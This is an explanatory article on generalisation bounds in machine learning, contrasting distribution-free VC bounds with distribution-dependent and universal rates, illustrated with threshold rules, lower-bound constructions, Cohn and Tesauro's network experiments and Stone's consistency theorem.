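# Distribution-free and distribution-dependent generalisation bounds, and what each explains about learning curves

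## Learning curves and the kinds of bound

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm receives examples with known answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. Generalisation is the rule's success on cases outside those examples. A learning curve plots the expected error on new data against n, the number of training examples, for one learner and one source of data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on that error, or on the difference between that error and the error on the training examples. The classical bounds set the same limit for every source of data. But measured curves fall at very different speeds on different sources, and since at least 1990 researchers have disputed how much a common limit can explain about them.

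### The learning problem

A data distribution P assigns probabilities to pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. Much of the theory concerns the simplest case, where y is either 0 or 1. The learner is given a sample of n pairs drawn independently from P, but not P itself.

A rule h (also called a "hypothesis", "concept" or "classifier") gives a label to every input. Its error, er(h), is the probability that it mislabels the input in a fresh pair drawn from P. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules under consideration, for example all rules that divide the plane with a straight line, or all rules that a neural network of a certain design can compute.

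The learner cannot calculate er(h), because it depends on P, but it can calculate the training error, the fraction of the sample that h mislabels. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a rule in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, count most of the successful applications of deep networks as examples of ERM. ERM is a family of learners, because many rules may tie for the fewest errors and ERM does not specify which to choose.

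In the realizable setting, the class contains rules with error zero or arbitrarily close to it, and the learning curve should fall to zero. The agnostic setting drops that assumption. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, no rule can get below an error of 0.1, and a curve that levels off there does not mean the learner has failed. Agnostic results therefore concern the excess error, er(h) minus the lowest error in the class. Some authors instead subtract the lowest error that any rule could reach. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) divides this larger excess into an approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class and stays constant as n grows, and an estimation error, which shrinks with more data and alone gives the learning curve its shape.

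### Learning curves and training curves

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the learning curve as the average error at each sample size n. This average, E[er(ĥₙ)], is taken over all samples of size n from P, where ĥₙ is the rule trained on a given sample. The curve uses an average because a single training set can give an unusually low or high error by chance.

P is unknown in practice, so experimenters estimate learning curves by repeatedly splitting a dataset, training on one part and testing on the other. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) did this for a wide range of standard learners on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose somewhere as data increased, or that the curve broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The share depended heavily on the learner and was 1.5% for decision trees and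 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to each class. An upper bound on error can still hold for an ill-behaved curve, because the curve only has to stay below it.

"Learning curve" also often refers to error against the number of optimisation steps on a fixed sample, especially in work on neural networks. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls curves over examples "observation" learning curves and curves over steps "iteration" learning curves. More steps bring a computation closer to completion, while more examples reduce ignorance of P. Gradient descent on a smooth and strongly convex function (roughly, a bowl with curvature everywhere) shrinks its optimisation error by a constant factor per step, and so exponentially, but the learning curve for the same problem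 can be a slow power law. Novikov insists that calling a curve exponential means little unless the quantity on the horizontal axis is specified.

### Power laws and exponentials

Two shapes recur throughout the subject. In a power law, error = A·n^(−β), and β is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log A − β·log n,

which is a straight line of slope −β on log-log axes. In an exponential, error = A·e^(−γn), and

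log(error) = log A − γn.

An error that decays exponentially in n appears as a straight line only if the error axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is linear in n. On log-log axes, the curve bends downward and gets steeper as n grows.

A power-law curve with β = 1/2 and an exponential curve with γ = 0.01 can both pass through an error of 0.1 at n = 100. The power law then reaches 0.01 at n = 10,000. The exponential falls to about 0.00001 by n = 1,000 and about 10^(−44) by n = 10,000.

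Power-law and exponential learning curves can be hard to tell apart from measurements. Over a short range of n they can look much alike, and a nonzero floor flattens either curve unless one subtracts it first. Most of the fitting studies that Viering and Loog review favour power laws. But in one of these studies, which used decision trees on 121 datasets, some simple formula fitted well in 86 cases, and an exponential with a floor was the best candidate in 64 of those.

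The same learner can produce both shapes. Novikov analyses one that only memorises, so it handles a situation correctly if and only if that situation occurred in training. With K equally likely situations, the expected error is about e^(−n/K). If instead the i-th most common situation has probability proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, the error follows a power law with exponent β = 1 − 1/a, because rare situations keep appearing for the first time. For example, a = 2 gives β = 1/2. This learner never generalises from one situation to another, so it is a poor model of most machine learning, but it shows that changing the source alone can change the curve's shape.

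Cohn and Tesauro (1990) found the same split in experiments with learners that do generalise. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* compares the average error of networks trained on a variety of simple functions with the best-known distribution-free bound, which falls as 1/n. The error fell exponentially on some tasks and as 1/n on others, where the constant factor was close to the one in the bound.

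### Three kinds of bound

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) sorts generalisation bounds by whether their value depends on the data distribution, the training sample, or neither.

A **distribution-free bound** has the same value for every data distribution that the theorem allows. The standard example depends on the sample size n and the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) points out that a network trained on a given number of examples will typically make more errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, than on the handwritten digits of MNIST, even though the VC bound is the same for both. Distribution-free bounds still require an independent sample, and many cover only realizable distributions.

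A **distribution-dependent bound** contains some property of P, such as a variance, a noise level or a dimension. Its value, or even its rate, can therefore differ between sources, as it must to explain why their learning curves differ. Applying the bound requires knowing that property. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, list the need to know the input distribution among the disadvantages of their own theory. This is a serious obstacle for a practitioner with a new dataset. It is less of an obstacle for a theorist studying why two sources give different curves, who can construct sources with the properties of interest.

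A **data-dependent bound** uses only quantities calculated from the training sample or the learned rule. Rivasplata and colleagues recommend such bounds for comparing and certifying predictors, since the learner can train on all its data and still provide a guarantee with the rule. Like a VC bound, a data-dependent bound can be valid for every distribution, but its value varies with the sample, so it can reflect P even when P is unknown.

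### The order of the quantifiers

There is a second way to let a guarantee depend on the distribution, and it involves no named property of P at all. Let R(n) be a candidate rate, such as 1/n or e^(−n). In the realizable setting, the two guarantees are:

- **Uniform:** there is a learner, and *there are constants* C, c > 0, such that *for every distribution* P, E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ C·R(cn) for all n.
- **Universal:** there is a learner such that *for every distribution* P *there are constants* C, c > 0 with E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ C·R(cn) for all n.

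The uniform and universal versions use the same inequality and differ only in the order of "for every distribution" and "there are constants". The uniform version requires one pair of constants for all distributions, while the universal version lets the constants depend on the distribution. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) also identifies the order of quantifiers as the distinguishing feature in the agnostic setting, where excess error replaces error.

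*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) notes that a uniform guarantee implies the universal one at the same rate. The converse is false, and because the universal guarantee is weaker, it can sometimes hold with a much faster rate R.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the universal guarantee is closer to practice. Someone who plots a learning curve keeps the data distribution fixed and adds data. The uniform guarantee bounds the largest error over all distributions at each sample size n, and the distribution that attains it may differ between n = 100 and n = 1,000. Plotting those largest errors against n gives the upper envelope of the learning curves, which need not resemble the curve for any single distribution.

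Unlike a uniform bound, a universal bound doesn't let us calculate how many examples will suffice for a target error, because its constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution. Even when the universal rate is exponential, the learning curve may show no sign of exponential decline for the first million examples.

### Threshold rules with and without a gap

In a small example, the inputs are numbers in [0, 1] and the class consists of threshold rules, which assign label 1 at or above some cut t and label 0 below it. This class has VC dimension 1. The true threshold is 1/2 and the labels contain no noise, so the setting is realizable. The learner cuts midway between the largest example with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. It makes no training errors, so it is a form of ERM.

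Suppose first that the inputs are uniform. Let a be the distance from 1/2 to the nearest example on the left, and b the distance to the nearest on the right. The learner cuts at 1/2 + (b − a)/2 and mislabels only the inputs between that cut and 1/2. Because the inputs are uniform, the probability of landing in that interval equals its length, so the error is |a − b|/2.

The chance that a stretch of length s contains none of the n examples is (1 − s)^n, which is about e^(−ns). So a and b, the distances from 1/2 to the nearest example on each side, behave like two independent exponential variables, each with mean 1/n. Exponential variables are memoryless, so however large the smaller distance is, the larger one exceeds it by 1/n on average. Hence |a − b| has mean about 1/n, and the expected error is half that, about 1/(2n).

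Now remove all inputs within a small distance g of the threshold and spread the probability evenly over what remains, a total length of 1 − 2g. Measure a and b from the edges of this gap. The cut again misses 1/2 by |a − b|/2. But the examples now sit slightly closer together, so this miss is roughly exponential with mean (1 − 2g)/(2n), and a miss smaller than g costs nothing, since no inputs lie there. The error calculation has two factors:

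1. The miss exceeds g with probability about exp(−2gn/(1 − 2g)).
2. When it does, the part beyond g again has mean (1 − 2g)/(2n), by the same lack of memory. Dividing by 1 − 2g turns this length into a probability, 1/(2n).

The expected error is therefore about **exp(−2gn/(1 − 2g))/(2n)**, which reduces to the first formula when g = 0.

| n | Expected error, g = 0 | Expected error, g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
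| 20 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00065 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | below 10^(−12) |

These are approximations. Exact integration at n = 20 gives 0.024 and 0.015 if the learner uses the end of the interval whenever one side has no examples.

On log-log axes, the first column is a straight line of slope −1. The second is close to that line at first and departs from it around n = 1/(2g) = 50. An experimenter who stopped at 20 examples would have little reason to suspect that the two sources differ in kind.

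The exponential curve needs both a source with a gap and a learner that cuts near the middle of it. Another form of ERM, which cuts exactly at the smallest example with label 1, also makes no training errors, but it mislabels every input between the right edge of the gap and that example. The probability of that stretch averages about 1/n, whatever the value of g.

The example also shows how the two guarantees differ. For the midpoint learner and any fixed g > 0, the error falls exponentially, with c = 2g/(1 − 2g). When g = 0.01, c is about 0.02. When g = 0.0001, c is about 0.0002, so the steep decline starts only after some 5,000 examples. Because c goes to zero as g shrinks, no single positive c works for every gap. At each n, sources with gaps far below 1/(2n) have errors close to 1/(2n), so the upper envelope of this family of exponential curves is a power law. If sources without any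 gap are also allowed, even the universal rate for thresholds on the real line is no better than 1/n, a result that Bousquet and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans.

At n = 1,000 the two columns of the table differ by a factor of several hundred million. Both columns have the same hypothesis class, VC dimension, true threshold and learner, so some property of the data source accounts for the different curves.

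## Guarantees for every distribution: the VC theory

Someone with a new dataset rarely knows whether its source has a gap at the threshold, or any other property that would make the learning curve fall quickly. The classical response is to assume nothing about the source. A learner can check whether a rule fits its examples, but it can't check an assumption about inputs it has never seen in the same way. If such an assumption is false, any guarantee that depends on it is void, and the training error may not reveal the problem.

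In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when the observed frequencies of a whole collection of events approach their true probabilities together. They first looked for conditions that do not depend on the distribution. In 1984 Leslie Valiant built a similar requirement into a model of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a rule with error at most ε, and the number of examples that suffices may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution P.

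Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). Their opening example is the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner sees a random sample of men, each correctly labelled, and outputs the smallest rectangle in the height-weight plane that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only on men who fall between the two. To bound the error, they mark off a strip with probability ε/4 along each side of the true rectangle. If every strip contains an example, the error is at most ε. A given strip misses all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so the error exceeds ε with probability at most 4e^(−εn/4). For ε = 0.05 and an allowed failure probability of δ = 0.05,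 a sample of 351 men is enough, whatever the joint distribution of height and weight in the population.

### Shattering and the growth function

The argument about strips relies on the shape of a rectangle. The general theory counts labellings instead. Given m inputs, the rules in a class H can label them in at most 2^m ways. If H produces all 2^m labellings, it **shatters** those inputs. The **growth function** Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that H produces on any m inputs. The VC dimension v is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m, or infinity if there is no largest m.

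A threshold can cut m inputs, ordered from left to right, in m + 1 places, so Π(m) = m + 1. One input can receive either label, but no threshold rule gives label 1 to the left input of a pair and 0 to the right one, so v = 1. Intervals shatter two points but not three, since no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Half-spaces (rules that cut the input space with a flat boundary) have v = D + 1 for D input coordinates. Finite unions of intervals shatter sets of every size, so their VC dimension is infinite.

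A finite v has a strong consequence. For m ≥ v,

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,v) ≤ (em/v)^v,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. To see why, remove one input x from a set of m. The number of labellings of the full set equals the number on the other m − 1 inputs, plus the number of those that H can extend with either label at x. The labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter v of the other inputs, because H would then shatter v + 1 inputs once x came back. So the count for (m, v) is at most the count for (m − 1, v) plus the count for (m − 1, v − 1), and the sum of binomial coefficients obeys the same recurrence. With v = 10 and m = 1,000, the class produces at most about 2 × 10^24 labellings out of some 10^301 conceivable ones.

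### Deriving the realizable bound

Suppose that some rule in H labels everything correctly, and call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A particular bad rule fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The union bound adds up the probabilities of separate failures, so the chance that some bad rule in a finite class fits the sample is at most |H|·e^(−εn). For an infinite class, even one as simple as the thresholds, this sum gives no useful bound. The solution is to compare the training sample with a second sample that exists only in the proof. Blumer and colleagues' version for the realizable setting has the following steps.

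1. Let A be the event that some bad rule makes no errors on the n training examples. Draw n more examples from P, and let B be the event that some rule makes no errors on the first n and at least εn/2 errors on the second n.
2. If A occurs, pick a bad rule that fits the training sample. The second sample is independent of that choice, so the rule makes more than εn errors there on average. It makes at least εn/2 with probability at least one half, provided that n ≥ 2/ε. Hence P(A) ≤ 2·P(B).
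3. Fix the pool of 2n examples and shuffle it. All 2n came independently from one source, so every way of splitting them into halves is equally likely. Take one labelling of the pool by H that contains ℓ errors, with ℓ ≥ εn/2. All ℓ errors land in the second half with probability n(n − 1)…(n − ℓ + 1) / [2n(2n − 1)…(2n − ℓ + 1)]. Each factor on top is at most half the one below it, so this is at most 2^(−ℓ), and so at most 2^(−εn/2).
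4. Rules that label the pool identically succeed or fail together. The union bound therefore needs only one term per labelling, and there are at most Π(2n) of them, so P(B) ≤ Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2).

Together these give P(A) ≤ 2·Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2). (When n < 2/ε the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality is trivial.) Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that makes no training errors satisfies

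**er(h) ≤ (2/n)·[log₂ Π(2n) + log₂(2/δ)].**

The distribution drops out at step 3. Once the pool is fixed, the shuffle is the only randomness left, and it works the same way for every source. The proof then removes the remaining dependence on the pool by replacing the number of labellings on that pool with the maximum, Π(2n).

### Some values of the bound

For thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Π(2n) = 2,001. The two logarithms are 10.97 and 5.32, so the bound is about 0.033. The midpoint learner's true expected error on uniform inputs is 0.0005, about 65 times smaller.

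Part of that factor comes from comparing different quantities. The bound covers the worst rule that fits the sample, with 95% confidence, while 0.0005 is the average error of one well-chosen rule. The argument about strips allows a fairer comparison. If the stretches of probability ε on each side of the true threshold both contain an example, every threshold that fits the sample has error at most ε. The chance that either stretch is empty is at most 2e^(−εn). Setting this to δ gives an error bound of ln(2/δ)/n, or 0.0037, which also holds for every distribution. So a factor of about nine is slack in the general proof, which uses only the number of ways thresholds can label a sample.

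Larger classes need far more data. The handwritten digits in MNIST have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so half-spaces on them have v = 785. Suppose some half-space separates two groups of digits perfectly. With all 60,000 training images, and (2en/v)^v for the growth function, the bound on the error is about 0.23. The bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 9,500, and it falls to 0.01 only at about 2.2 million images.

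If v exceeds n, the bound gives no information. The class then produces more than 2^n labellings on some 2n inputs, so log₂ Π(2n) is greater than n and the bound is greater than 2, but an error rate can't exceed 1. For large neural networks, v often exceeds n, which is one reason for the later dispute over whether uniform convergence can explain why they generalise.

Without the realizable assumption, the guarantee is weaker still. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the probability that some event in a collection has a frequency more than ε away from its true probability is at most 4·Π(2n)·e^(−ε²n/8). Here the events are the errors of the rules in H. For thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, training error is within 0.31 of true error for all rules at once. The excess error of ERM is at most twice that gap, because training error can be too low for the chosen rule and too high for the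 best one.

Later authors improved the constants. *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds* (Vayatis and Azencott, 1999) lists eight distribution-free versions, in which the factor multiplying ε²n in the exponent ranges from 1/32 to 2. The original bound has 1/8, and 2 is the best possible.

### The optimal uniform rates

In the realizable setting, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee for all distributions is of order v/n. In the agnostic setting, the lowest excess error it can guarantee is of order √(v/n). Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many examples in the realizable setting and four times as many in the agnostic setting.

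The square root comes from random variation in the number of training errors. If the best rule has error near zero, that number varies very little for it, and even one training error is strong evidence against a rule. If the best rule is wrong on 30% of cases, the learner has to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31%, and random variation in the observed rate shrinks only as n^(−1/2). *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) presents a learner that attains the best distribution-free rate at every fixed value of the lowest error in the class, from v/n when that error is zero to √(v/n) when it is large.

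The realizable bound derived above is of order (v/n)·log(n/v), slightly worse than v/n. A better proof cannot remove the logarithm for ERM in general, because some rules that fit the sample perfectly are suboptimal. In 2016 the learning theorist Steve Hanneke constructed a learner that attains v/n. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the same rate for a much simpler learner, which splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a rule to each, and takes a majority vote. In the agnostic setting, ERM is optimal. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits the mathematician Michel Talagrand's 1994 work with the techniques that show this.

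Sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986, also gives distribution-free bounds. A compression scheme keeps a few of the examples, perhaps with some extra bits, and reconstructs from them a rule that fits the whole sample. For thresholds, the scheme needs to keep only one example, the smallest input with label 1, and the rule places its cut there. The other n − 1 examples act as a test set for the rule, and a union bound over the n possible choices of the kept example bounds the error by about ln(n/δ)/(n − 1). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0099, less than a third of the bound from the growth function.

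Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class with finite VC dimension has a scheme whose size depends only on v. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it does, but with a size exponential in v. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to O(v² log² v) examples plus O(v log² v) bits. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon obtained the result autonomously. Sally Floyd and Warmuth's 1995 conjecture that linear size is achievable remains open, as Chernikov (2026) notes in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. The near-quadratic scheme does not improve the v/n rate, since a size near v² gives an error bound near v²/n. It matters because it shows that when a class is learnable for every distribution, a learner can also summarise any realizable sample, however large, in a number of examples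 polynomial in v.

### A hard source for each sample size

The rate v/n is optimal because, for each n, every learner has an error of order v/n on some source. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) show this in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* with a construction that goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and others. It uses v inputs that the class shatters. The first v − 1 have probability 1/n each, and the last has all the remaining probability. The last input always has label 0, and fair coin tosses fix the labels of the others before the learner sees any data.

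Since the class shatters these inputs, some rule in it fits whatever labels the coins produce, so the source is realizable. The sample misses a given light input with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 1/e. No learner can do better than guess the label of an input that it has not seen, and the guess is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least about

(v − 1) · (1/n) · (1/e) · (1/2) = **(v − 1)/(2en)**.

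This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one fixed labelling gives an error at least as large. For v = 785 and n = 60,000 the value is 0.0024, about a hundredth of the upper bound of 0.23. The true worst case for ERM lies between these bounds.

The agnostic version makes the labels of the light inputs noisy. Each light input has label 1 with probability either 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c, and the learner must find out which. That takes about 1/c² observations of the input, so Devroye and Lugosi choose c just small enough for the learner to fail. The lower bound is then proportional to √(L(v − 1)/n), where L is the lowest error in the class.

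In both constructions, the source depends on n. In the realizable one, the light inputs have probability 1/n, and in the agnostic one the noise also depends on n. Devroye and Lugosi point out that their bad distributions vary with n. For example, the hard source built for v = 11 and n = 100 has ten light inputs with probability 0.01 each. A learner that memorises what it has seen and otherwise guesses has expected error 0.05 × 0.99^n on this source, which is 0.018 at n = 100 but 0.000002 at n = 1,000. A source built for n = 1,000 gives an error of 0.0018 at that sample size. The error falls exponentially on each of these sources, and the 1/n rate appears only if the source changes as n grows. Strong minimax lower bounds address whether a single source can also keep a learner near the worst-case rate.

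### The upper envelope

The same thing happens for thresholds with a gap, a family of sources that was not designed to be difficult. The table gives the midpoint learner's expected error for three values of the gap's half-width g, beside the upper envelope of the whole family.

| n | g = 0.01 | g = 0.001 | g = 0.0001 | Upper envelope, 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00065 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
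| 1,000 | 7 × 10^(−13) | 0.000067 | 0.00041 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | below 10^(−90) | 10^(−13) | 0.0000068 | 0.00005 |

All three curves eventually fall below the envelope. Nobody evaluates a learning algorithm by measuring such an envelope. Bousquet and colleagues explain that this would require measuring learning curves for many different data distributions and keeping only the largest error at each n.

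A distribution-free bound is the same function of n for every source it covers, so it cannot explain why learning curves differ between those sources. At n = 1,000, for example, the bound is 0.033 for every source in the table. Tighter constants would not change this, and neither would an exact formula for the worst case.

The second half of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence that depends on the distribution P. Frequencies converge to probabilities uniformly over the class if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labellings the class produces on a random sample of size n, divided by n, tends to zero. For example, the class of all open subsets of an interval has infinite VC dimension, so no guarantee covers every P. But if P puts all its probability on K points, the class produces at most 2^K labellings on any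 sample drawn from P. The ratio is then at most K/n, so uniform convergence holds for that P.

Vayatis and Azencott report that most criticisms of VC theory start from its worst-case character. They cite Dale Schuurmans's complaint that there is no practical evidence that pathological distributions must be taken into account. Their remedy keeps the form of the VC bound but adapts the exponent to a restricted family of distributions. For example, if every event has probability at most 0.1, the factor multiplying ε²n rises from 2 to at least about 2.7. This meaningfully reduces the sample size needed, but the bound still depends on n in essentially the same way.

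### Cohn and Tesauro's experiments

Cohn and Tesauro tested whether average learning curves resemble the worst-case form. In their simplest pair of tasks, the networks had 50 inputs and no hidden units, so the class was the half-spaces, with v = 51. In the "majority" task, the inputs were binary and the correct output was 1 if more than half of them were 1. In the "real-valued threshold" task, the inputs were numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct output was 1 if their sum exceeded 25. The two tasks had the same class and, in effect, the same target rule, but different input distributions.

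They trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. They discarded the runs that failed to converge, 3.8% for the majority task and 7.7% for the threshold task. A second pair of tasks used 26 inputs and three hidden units, and the correct output depended on whether the last input disagreed with the majority function, or with the threshold function, of the other 25. For this pair, they trained 40 networks at each sample size up to 1,000 and fitted the curves from n = 200 upwards.

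| Task | Inputs | r², exponential fit | r², 1/n fit | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued threshold | real | 0.943 | 0.996 | 1/n |
| Majority-XOR | binary | 0.994 | 0.940 | exponential |
| Threshold-XOR | real (one binary) | 0.959 | 0.997 | 1/n |

For the majority task, the exponential fit was again better than the 1/n fit, with an r² of 0.982. To judge the fits in absolute terms, Cohn and Tesauro generated artificial data from each fitted curve, with realistic noise, and checked how often the real data fitted the curve better than the artificial data did. For majority, the real data fitted better than 40% of the artificial datasets for the exponential curve, but only 6% for the 1/n curve. For majority-XOR, this check was inconclusive, and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than a pure exponential.

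The explanation for the exponential curves was unclear. Some statistical theories of the time predicted them when there is a gap between zero and the next possible error rate. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992) found no evidence of such a gap. A half-space on 50 binary inputs can differ from the majority rule on a single input vector, which gives an error of 2^(−50). That is technically a gap, but exploiting it with the simple union-bound argument would take more than 10^15 examples, and the experiments stopped at 500.

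Bousquet and colleagues cite these results as evidence that practical learning rates can be much faster than PAC theory predicts. But on the real-valued tasks the error stayed within a roughly constant factor of the theoretical bounds, and in 1990 Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to expected performance than people had realised. The close numerical match was with a bound by David Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which strictly applies to an ideal Bayesian learner and may not cover these networks. The bound derived in this section is still above 1 at v = 51 and n = 500. The experiments therefore support a 1/n rate for some ordinary sources, but not the large constants in the classical proofs. The sample sizes are too small to show how any of the curves behave in the long run.

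### A guarantee is not a forecast

A defender of the VC theory can accept all of this and reply that a guarantee serves a different purpose from a prediction. Someone who must decide how much data to collect, before seeing any, wants a sample size that will be sufficient. A forecast of the average learning curve is of limited use for that decision, since the actual source may be worse than average. A guarantee that overstates the required sample size tenfold can still be useful, so long as that much data can be collected. On this view, the VC bound can lie far above most learning curves without being defective.

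The reply is sound, and it also concedes the point about explanation. The theory does explain several things, though, and they concern the class more than the curve:

- **Which classes are learnable.** Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner can meet Valiant's demand for a class if and only if its VC dimension is finite, apart from trivial classes and some technical conditions. There is nothing in between: either the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, or no number suffices for all distributions.
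- **How many examples suffice.** Any rule in the class that fits the sample will do once n reaches the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8v/ε)·log₂(13/ε). For the medium-build rectangles, with v = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 5,100 men, against 351 from the argument about strips. The extra examples are the price of a theorem that applies to every class.
- **What a larger class costs.** The number of examples needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to v, up to a logarithm.

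Enlarging the class can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the boundaries on MNIST-sized images may be quadratic instead of flat, v rises from 785 to 308,505, the number of coefficients in a quadratic function of 784 pixels. When the probability is spread evenly over 308,505 inputs that this class shatters, a sample of 60,000 leaves at least 248,505 of them unseen, and every learner has an expected error of at least 0.40 for some labelling. No distribution-free theorem for the class can therefore guarantee an expected error below 0.40 with 60,000 images. If a learner with quadratic boundaries does much better on real digits, the explanation must involve some property of the digits.

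## Guarantees without a parametric model: consistency and smoothness

A learner that chooses among half-spaces can never beat the best half-space, however much data it gets. A larger class removes that limit but weakens the VC guarantee. If the class has infinite VC dimension, the guarantee disappears. Devroye and Lugosi point out that in that case, for every learner and every n, there is a realizable source on which the expected error exceeds a fixed constant. From the late 1960s, statisticians including Thomas Cover, Charles Stone, Luc Devroye and László Györfi studied learners with no fixed class. They wanted to know whether, and how fast, such a learner approaches the lowest error any rule could reach.

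The theory is simplest for regression, where y can be any real number and the learner pays the square of its mistake. The best prediction at x is the average label there, m(x) = E[y | x], called the regression function. For any prediction function f,

E(f(x) − y)² = E(m(x) − y)² + E(f(x) − m(x))².

The first term on the right is noise that no rule can remove. The second is the excess error, called "error" below unless stated otherwise. The same theory covers classification. If labels are 0 or 1, m(x) is the probability of label 1, and predicting 1 whenever m(x) ≥ 1/2 gives the lowest possible error rate, the Bayes error. If a learner compares an estimate of m with 1/2 instead, its error rate exceeds the Bayes error by at most twice the square root of the estimate's squared error.

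### Local averages

These learners predict the label at x by averaging the labels of nearby examples, and they differ in what counts as nearby.

- The **k-nearest-neighbour estimate** averages the labels of the k examples closest to x.
- The **partitioning estimate** divides the input space into cells, usually cubes of side h, and averages the labels in the cell that contains x.
- The **kernel estimate** averages over a window of radius h centred on x, often with more weight on the closest examples.

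All three involve the same compromise between averaging out noise and following changes in m. *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions* (Györfi, 2018) illustrates it with 200 simulated points on the interval from −1 to 1. With cells of width 0.1, about ten examples fall in each cell and the partitioning estimate has an error of 0.0036. With a width of 0.03, each average covers only about three noisy labels and the error rises to 0.062. With a width of 0.5, the noise averages out, but the estimate is constant within each cell while m varies, and the error is 0.013.

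### Stone's theorem

In 1977 Stone proved that suitable local averages are **universally consistent**, meaning that their expected error tends to zero for every distribution of (x, y) in which y² has a finite mean. The regression function may be discontinuous everywhere, and the inputs may be discrete, continuous or a mixture.

The theorem covers any estimate of the form Σ Wᵢ(x)·yᵢ, where the weight Wᵢ(x) depends on the inputs in the sample but not on their labels. It has five conditions:

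1. For any nonnegative function of the inputs, the expected weighted average is at most a constant times the function's mean.
2. The absolute weights have a bounded sum.
3. The total weight on examples further from x than any fixed distance tends to zero.
4. The weights sum to 1 in the limit.
5. The sum of the squared weights tends to zero, so no single example dominates.

For k nearest neighbours, each weight is 1/k, so the squared weights sum to 1/k and condition 5 requires k → ∞. Condition 3 holds if k/n → 0, because the k-th neighbour then approaches x. For cubes of side h, the corresponding requirements are h → 0 and nh^D → ∞, which make the cubes shrink slowly enough that the number of examples in a typical cube still grows. Devroye and Wagner (1980), in *Distribution-Free Consistency Results in Nonparametric Discrimination and Regression Function Estimation*, proved consistency for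 kernel estimates under the same requirements on h.

The proof treats noise and approximation separately. Label noise contributes an error equal to the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, and this vanishes by condition 5. The approximation error arises because m at the neighbours differs from m at x. If m is uniformly continuous, condition 3 makes this difference small. If it is not, we can approximate m as closely as we like in mean square with a bounded, uniformly continuous function, and condition 1 ensures that replacing m with that function adds little error.

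This replacement makes the theorem universal, but it also prevents the proof from giving a rate. The continuous substitute may have to oscillate quickly to stay close to m, and the conditions don't limit how quickly. Averaging works only once the neighbours are closer together than those oscillations, which can take arbitrarily many examples.

### Why no rate can accompany universal consistency

A better proof wouldn't help, because at any fixed sample size every learner does almost as badly as guessing on some source. The coin-toss argument from the VC lower bound, applied to K equally likely inputs, gives an expected error rate of at least half of (1 − 1/K)^n, the probability that a fresh input is absent from a sample of n examples. With n = 10^8 and K = 10^10, the lower bound is 0.495, although a perfect rule exists.

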